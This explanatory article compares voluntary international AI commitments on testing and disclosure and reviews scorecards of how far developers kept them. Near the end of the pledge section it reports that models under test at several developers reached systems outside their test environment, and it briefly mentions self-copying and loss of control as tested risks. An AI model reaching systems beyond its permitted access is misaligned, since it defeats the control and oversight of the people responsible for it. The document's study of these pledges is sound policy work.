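# Effects of voluntary international AI commitments on developer testing and disclosure

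## What the commitments asked developers to test and disclose

A voluntary AI commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to follow a text that carries no legal penalty for breach. Governments began to agree on general principles for AI in 2019. From 2023 they asked developers for more specific promises about how to test models and what to tell the public about the results. Most of these promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A signatory is a company that has publicly agreed to a given text.

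Most of the texts mention the same few practices. Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm, for example by coaxing it into explaining how to make a nerve agent. In a third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer, such as a government institute or a hired auditor, does the testing. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published, company-wide policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. An incident report describes a harm, failure or near miss that involved an AI system and happened after or outside planned testing.

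It is easy to run together two questions about such promises. Compliance means doing what the pledge says, for whatever reason. The pledge effect is the difference between what a developer did and what it would have done without the pledge. Suppose a company already red-teams every major model, signs a pledge to red-team its models, and carries on as before. It complies fully, and the pledge effect is zero. (If competition would otherwise have pushed that company to drop the tests, the effect is real, although nobody outside can see any change.)

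Compliance usually leaves evidence, such as a published report, but researchers have to infer what a company would have done without the pledge. Two problems make this difficult. The first is selection, which means that companies that already behave as a pledge asks tend to be the ones that sign it. The second is confounding, which occurs when another cause, such as a new law or a rival's release, acts at the same time as the pledge, so observers can mistake its effects for the pledge's.

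### The texts side by side

The main texts differ a good deal in how much they leave to the company's own judgement. Only a few carry a date.

| Text | Who signed | What to test | What to publish | Incidents | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Governments | Safety, in general terms | General information about AI systems | No reporting promise | None | Nobody at company level |
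| White House commitments (2023) | 7 companies, then 8 more, then 1 more | Misuse, societal and national security risks, through internal and external red-teaming | A report on each significant new public release in scope | "Work toward" sharing information on risks and attempts to get round safeguards | None | Nobody named |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Governments | Potentially harmful capabilities | Plans for measuring and reducing risk | No reporting promise | None | Nobody named |
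| G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct (2023) | G7 governments issued it; no list of company signatories | Risks across a system's life, with internal and independent external testing | Capabilities, limits and suitable uses; risk management policies | Share information and report incidents | None | Companies report on themselves |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks, against thresholds each company sets | A safety framework, and an account of how the company applies it | No reporting promise | Paris summit, February 2025 | Nobody named |
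| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (2026) | 13 companies | Performance across languages, cultures and uses | Anonymised, aggregated usage data | No reporting promise | Next AI summit, for the usage data | Companies report on themselves |
| US Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (2026) | 6 companies | Capabilities and alignment; unintended access to other systems | Nothing under the four layers of control | Fix problems and report to the board | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee |
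| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Company participants, no list of signatories | General aims | General aims | None announced | None announced | Nobody named |

### Principles for governments, promises from companies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), summarises them as saying that AI should be inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. Governments, not companies, sign up to the principles. The OECD revised the text in 2024, when generative AI was already in wide use, but the principles stayed general. A developer could claim to be "transparent" after publishing either a web page or a two-hundred-page technical report. It is hard to say what would count as a breach,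 so compliance is close to unmeasurable. *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the principles' influence on governments rather than developers, noting that British guidance drew on them for years.

The White House commitments of July 2023 were much more specific. They came from a single government, but they have become the best-studied AI pledge, and many of the same companies later signed the international ones. Critics immediately objected that the agreement lacked enforcement, as Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence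 Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

There are eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, and four of them bear on testing and disclosure. Under the first, companies promise internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of models within scope. They are to give significant attention to several dangers:

- help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons
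- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of letting a model use tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Under the sixth commitment, companies promise to publish a report, in effect a system card, for every significant new public release within scope. The report should cover the model's safety evaluations, its important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as fairness, and the results of the adversarial testing the company used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. Under the first commitment, companies also promise to describe their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports.

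In one of the other two commitments, signatories agree to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for this. In the other, which covers the period after release, they agree to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find weaknesses, or to extend their existing bug bounty programmes to AI. Neither commitment includes a promise to publish incident reports.

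Several qualifiers limit these promises. Companies promised to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". This limit is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help someone do the same. But the company alone decides what is responsible to disclose, so a reader of a report with little detail cannot tell whether the company was being careful or was reluctant to share more. The red-teaming topics apply "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which the company also judges. Both the testing and the reporting promises apply to public releases, so they do not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

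The scope clause narrows the commitments further. In the September group's version, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The July version instead applies them only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, and lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new one would have to surpass. Both versions exempt models that were already in use on the day of signing. Under the July wording, a company that trailed its rivals could release its best model yet without having to report on it.

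The word "current" is also ambiguous, and anyone grading compliance has to choose a reading first. If it refers to the day of signature, the commitments cover more models each year, because nearly everything a company releases will beat its best model of 2023. If it refers to the day of each release, the commitments cover only models that beat the best existing one, and a cheaper model released a month after the flagship is exempt.

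The commitments set no deadline and appointed no inspector. The companies said only that they intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Soon after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. This fulfilled their promise to set up or join a forum. But the forum may not have resulted from the commitments, since the companies helped shape them and may have promised something they already planned to do.

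### Bletchley and Hiroshima

Governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ritchie and colleagues note that it was the first major international statement on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. The signatories said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation, among other means. They also encouraged developers to be open, as far as the context allowed, about their plans to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The declaration placed no obligations on companies. In a separate statement on the second day of the summit, several governments and developers agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models.

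Two days before that summit opened, the G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, which lists 11 actions. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using a mix of internal testing and independent external testing such as red-teaming. Others cover vulnerabilities and misuse after deployment, public reports on capabilities and limitations, and disclosure of the organisation's risk management policies. The code goes further than the White House text on incidents because one action explicitly includes reporting them among organisations, governments, civil society and academia, but it sets no fixed recipient or deadline.

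The code had no list of company signatories, so for more than a year nobody could tell which companies claimed to follow it. That changed on 7 February 2025, when a self-reporting questionnaire for companies launched. Nineteen companies' responses appeared on the OECD website in April 2025, according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *Reporting Framework*. Because companies report on themselves, filing a response does not show that a company follows the code.

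### Seoul and the first real deadline

The governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, with the agreement of sixteen organisations. The American ones were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The list was much more international than the White House one. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia later brought the total to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records these additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

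Nine of the first sixteen companies to sign the Seoul commitments had already signed the White House commitments. For them, much of the Seoul text was a renewal, because its preamble restates the eight White House promises, including red-teaming and public reporting, as "current best practices". Evidence that these nine companies were red-teaming their models in late 2024 therefore does not show which pledge, if either, led them to do so.

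The new element was a safety framework "focused on severe risks", which each signatory was to publish by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the required contents. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where it sees fit, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It also says how it will keep risk below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. Signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can bring the risk back below the thresholds.

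That last promise is the strongest in any of these texts, but its force depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. The text places a few constraints on these thresholds. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one, and companies should define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". That phrase appears four times in the eight numbered paragraphs, each time where the company might otherwise have had to involve someone else or start testing earlier.

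Under the commitments, companies should consider results from independent evaluators, their home governments and other bodies, but they do not promise to commission any outside tests. In the final paragraph, they agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models or their adherence to their own framework, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

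Signatories to the Seoul commitments promise to publish how they are implementing them, but may withhold anything that would raise risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information", if the harm would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home government. The White House text of July 2023 did not list commercial sensitivity as a reason to withhold test results, so the Seoul text is looser on this point. However, it covers more models, because it includes those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", whereas the White House text covered only models that surpassed them. Companies well behind the leaders may still have no model that the Seoul commitments cover.

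The commitments also let signatories change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided that they say so publicly and give reasons. A developer therefore breaches the commitments if it weakens its safety framework without saying so, though the weakening is not in itself a breach.

Despite these gaps, researchers can easily check whether each company named in the Seoul commitments published a framework by the deadline, which the earlier texts did not make possible. It is harder to tell whether the promise changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar frameworks before the summit, so the deadline changed little for them. Any effect is more likely to show among the companies that had no framework in May 2024.

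### New Delhi: a turn away from safety testing

The next set of company promises, made at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, covered other subjects. Safety was not a core theme of the summit, as the consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) observed. Signatories of these New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, puts the total at 13 companies.

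Under the first of the two commitments, companies analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, so that policymakers can see the effect on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, they improve how they evaluate their systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, the usage findings are due by the next AI summit, and companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima questionnaire.

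Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the two "a pair of safety commitments", a description that only partly fits. Multilingual evaluation could catch safety problems such as a model giving dangerous medical advice in Tamil but not in English. But neither commitment mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and neither renews the Seoul promise on thresholds. The New Delhi commitments added a new kind of disclosure, about how AI is used, without asking companies to disclose more about the dangers of their models.

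### The US pledges of 2026

Voluntary pledges in the United States returned to safety a few months later, first through an unpublished framework. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day review window in which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others and produced a framework for carrying out the reviews, but it kept the document private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re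 Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework remains private, outsiders cannot check whether companies follow it.

President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The document is public and is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the wording of these layers.

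1. Internal controls monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
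4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The accord is firmer on outside scrutiny than the Seoul commitments, which let a company answer "not at all". It also covers training, without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the company chooses the auditor, who examines whether the company's controls work as intended, a narrower question than whether the model is safe. The reports go to the board. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish anything, so a company could honour the accord in full and the public would still learn less than from an ordinary system card.

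Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

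The September text had no dates. Those came on 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies (by then the list gave SpaceX in place of xAI). According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and the independent review committees by 31 January 2027. A brief Chinese report, CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), adds that the companies will publish a roadmap of technical controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year. If that is correct, the roadmap would be the accord's first public document. LaCasse notes that nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a date.

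### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, published ten principles for AI at a reception given by King Charles at Buckingham Palace. They grew out of a meeting that the King had called at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, followed by confidential talks. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists themes that include human accountability, "prudence at the frontier" and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. The foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

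Press accounts disagree on whether anyone signed. LaCasse, following the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The foundation refers to "participants" from those companies and Amazon, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. The foundation's account is safer to rely on because it ran the talks. Under the principles, developers are to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", but the launch announcement did not specify any tests, reports or dates. In that respect, the principles are closer to the 2019 OECD text than to anything the same companies have signed since.

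It is too early to measure the effects of either pledge. As of early December 2026, the first deadline under the Joint Commitment is still weeks away, and the Dumfries House Principles are days old and have no deadline. Once the Joint Commitment's deadlines pass, the first evidence will be about compliance, namely whether each of the six companies has an auditor and a board committee. To attribute these arrangements to the pledge, researchers would need to know which companies already had them in September. They would also have to account for the events that led to the pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment, which gave them reason to tighten their controls even without a pledge.

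## Scorecards of company conduct and safety frameworks

Scorecards supply much of the published evidence on compliance. Researchers break a pledge or an ideal policy into separate items, search company documents for each one, and add up the scores. This makes it easy to compare companies and to see which promises they neglect. Scorecards are much weaker evidence of whether a pledge changed what companies did, because researchers usually scored companies only after they had signed and had no comparable group of non-signatories.

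### Sixteen companies and the White House pledge

Most of the eight White House commitments are worded too loosely to be marked simply as kept or broken. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text, and applied these to all 16 signatories. For each of the 480 scores, they looked for documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, blog posts and usage policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

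The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with 4. The table shows each company's total and its scores on the three of the eight commitments that most directly concern testing and disclosure.

| Company | Signed | Red-teaming | Public reporting | Third-party reporting | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 100% | 71% | 100% | 83% |
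| Anthropic | July 2023 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 67% | 86% | 50% | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 33% | 71% | 100% | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 33% | 86% | 50% | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 71% | 50% | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 67% | 86% | 0% | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 0% | 43% | 0% | 47% |
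| Cohere | September 2023 | 33% | 71% | 0% | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 0% | 43% | 50% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 0% | 43% | 50% | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 33% | 57% | 0% | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 0% | 14% | 0% | 13% |
| Average | | 35% | 64% | 34% | 53% |

Seven companies had published enough to earn the point for internal red-teaming, and eight had done so for external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list.

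The average for public reporting is much higher, but it combines two kinds of disclosure. Four of the seven indicators concern a model's capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and unsuitable uses, which a company might describe anyway in its product documentation and terms of service. The companies earned 55 of 64 possible points on these four. They earned 17 of 48 on the other three, which concern safety evaluations, societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations that satisfied the scorers.

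"Third-party reporting" here means bounties and prizes for outsiders who find flaws, not third-party evaluation. Half of the companies scored zero on it. A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign of inaction for this measure than for others, because a bounty hardly works unless outsiders know about it.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, which differ only because of how Palantir is scored. In the detailed tables, they give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models, while the lower average counts it as a zero.

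### From pledge text to score

The internal red-teaming indicator was based on companies' promise to conduct such testing in areas including "misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". To earn the point, a company had to distinguish its internal exercises from external ones and show that they covered at least those three areas. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises but scored zero because the scorers found no evidence that they covered those areas. Adobe scored zero for a similar reason. Amazon earned the point for describing manual red-teaming by its staff, although the written justification for its score does not mention the three areas.

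A zero means that the search did not find enough public evidence. The company may have run no tests, or it may have run them and described them vaguely or not at all. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it is the only one that a company comes close to breaching by staying silent.

The commitments' scope clause complicates Microsoft's score for safety evaluations. Microsoft signed the July version, which covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Wang and colleagues gave the company a zero based on Phi-4, a small model well short of that frontier, but the July version did not require Microsoft to report on Phi-4.

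Awarded points can also be misleading. Eight companies received full marks for watermarking because they make no models that generate audio or images. Those marks and Palantir's three default points make up about 35 of the 256 points awarded, or roughly one in seven. All 16 companies also earned a point for belonging to a US government consortium on AI safety. The 53% figure is best read as the share of the pledge for which companies either could show some relevant action or did not need to act.

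### Early and late signatories

In the paper's table, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September average 44.6%. Signing early probably doesn't explain the 24-point gap, because the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the scoring date.

A better explanation is that different kinds of company signed at each stage. Apart from Inflection, the July group consists of the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. Those six average 74.4%. Inflection signed on the same day as they did and scored 37%, below the September average. The September group includes companies such as Palantir and Scale AI that mostly build on or test other developers' models and have less of their own to report on. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the July companies' business practices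 already fitted the commitments better, which is selection. (Forum membership also counted directly towards two of the indicators on sharing information, so part of the Forum members' lead is built into the rubric.)

Estimating the effect of a pledge would require scores for the same companies from before July 2023 and for similar companies that never signed, and this study has neither. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a pledge, partly to clarify which actions they would not have taken otherwise.

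### Who kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published the safety framework that they promised:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI from the United States
- Cohere from Canada
- G42 from the United Arab Emirates
- Naver from South Korea

Six signatories have not published a safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are borderline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records that IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting these two as compliant raises the share of signatories that complied from 60% to 70%.

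According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

Nine of the twelve companies had no safety framework before the Seoul summit. Their new frameworks are a more promising sign that pledges have an effect than anything in the White House scores, though laws in the European Union and California have since given companies other reasons to write them.

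A typical framework covers two to four kinds of danger, usually chosen from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. For each, the company sets a capability level that would worry it and the safeguards it would then apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists conditions for halting development, efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, a timetable for evaluations, oversight arrangements and a procedure for updates.

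The frameworks vary a good deal in precision. OpenAI sets one threshold at AI that produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. xAI defines the misuse it wants to prevent as use of weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism that causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Many others use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful.

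### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve documents. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, and they drew their 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

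- risk identification, or how the company finds out what could go wrong
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how it decides how much risk is too much
- risk treatment, or what safeguards it will apply and how it will check that they work
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks the deciders

Each criterion is scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, with five steps in between. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

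The weights are nested, so a single practice can count for little in the total score. In an earlier version of the criteria, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), risk identification made up 25% of the total. The search for unknown risks made up 20% of risk identification, internal work made up 70% of that search, and sound methods made up 70% of the internal work. A company with an exemplary internal programme of open-ended red-teaming would have gained about 2.5 percentage points overall for its methods.

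The latest version of the study gives these scores:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
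| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI updated its company ratings in July 2026, so the current ratings may differ.

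The companies did especially badly on discovering new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% for having a process that might reveal dangers outside the categories it already tracks. None defined its risk tolerance by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they evaluate their models. Naver, one of the exceptions, tests its models every three months or whenever their performance rises sixfold. No company promised not to interfere with external evaluators' findings, and seven did not mention internal audit.

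One criterion, a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, closely resembles the strongest Seoul promise. No company scored above 50% on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, xAI with the wording that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The other eight scored 25% or less. A company can therefore publish a framework, as all twelve did, and still leave out most of the commitment central to the framework's purpose.

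Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and point out that risk management in frontier AI is young, so it would be unfair to read 34% as a failing mark. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%. Nearly half of the scale therefore lies beyond anything that any developer has put in writing. Still, the median company could almost triple its score by adopting its rivals' best provisions, which makes it hard to argue that better frameworks are impossible.

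No comparable scores exist from before the Seoul summit. The closest baseline is a 2023 assessment published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, involving 15 researchers, which compared company policies with 42 practices that the UK government had recommended. No company met more than 82% of the practices, and several met far fewer.

The two groups of researchers used different criteria and marked them differently, so the fall from 82% to 34% does not show that policies got worse. The older figure is more useful as a sign of how much companies already had in writing. A developer near the top of that ranking had adopted most of what the UK recommended before it signed anything at Seoul, so the pledges had less room to change what the leading companies did.

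### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their framework texts. Its summer 2026 index, the fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They were the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode. They chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then across domains, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F. The December 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*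 (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | D |
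| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores dropped sharply. Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI, for example, went from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points, in an edition with a new panel member and two new indicators.

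Four of the nine companies have not published a safety framework. Two of them signed at Seoul, and for safety frameworks Z.ai received a D- and Mistral an F. The other two did not sign, and Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek an F. Signing made no visible difference to these grades, though four companies are too few to prove much.

The reviewers saw a wide gap in testing between the top three companies and most of the rest. Even those three had not run controlled trials of how much their flagship models would help a person cause harm, and almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad use inside the company.

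The finding that drew most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises Anthropic's defence that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer and that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

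According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting alternative. The evidence supports this for the promises to pause. The revisions do not necessarily breach the Seoul text, which allows changes that a company announces and explains. But a pause that depends on what competitors do is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot contain, which makes no exception for competitors' actions.

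The retreat was not general, however. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks during the same period, and Meta's overall score rose.

### Objections and replies

A company's score depends heavily on who chooses the criteria. OpenAI received 83% from Wang and colleagues, 33% from SaferAI and a C from the Future of Life Institute's panel. The rankings agree more closely, at least at the top, where all three put Anthropic and OpenAI in the first two places. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its grades on safety frameworks.

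Below the top ranks, the order of companies depends on the scoring method. SaferAI places Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the institute's panel puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credit only explicit commitments in the frameworks, and that Google DeepMind's text uses more discretionary phrases. Other scorers also count research and model cards.

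Both academic-style studies address the criticism that their scores are subjective by explaining each one. Wang and colleagues published a justification for all 480 scores, and Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasoning for all 780 of theirs, so a reader who disagrees can change a score and recalculate. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among the reviewers or a split between Bs and Ds. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent.

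A more serious problem is that scorers have to infer conduct from documents. They will score a careful company too low if it publishes little, and will overrate one that has a good policy but ignores it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. Their criteria also record whether a process exists but not how good it is, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to catch anything.

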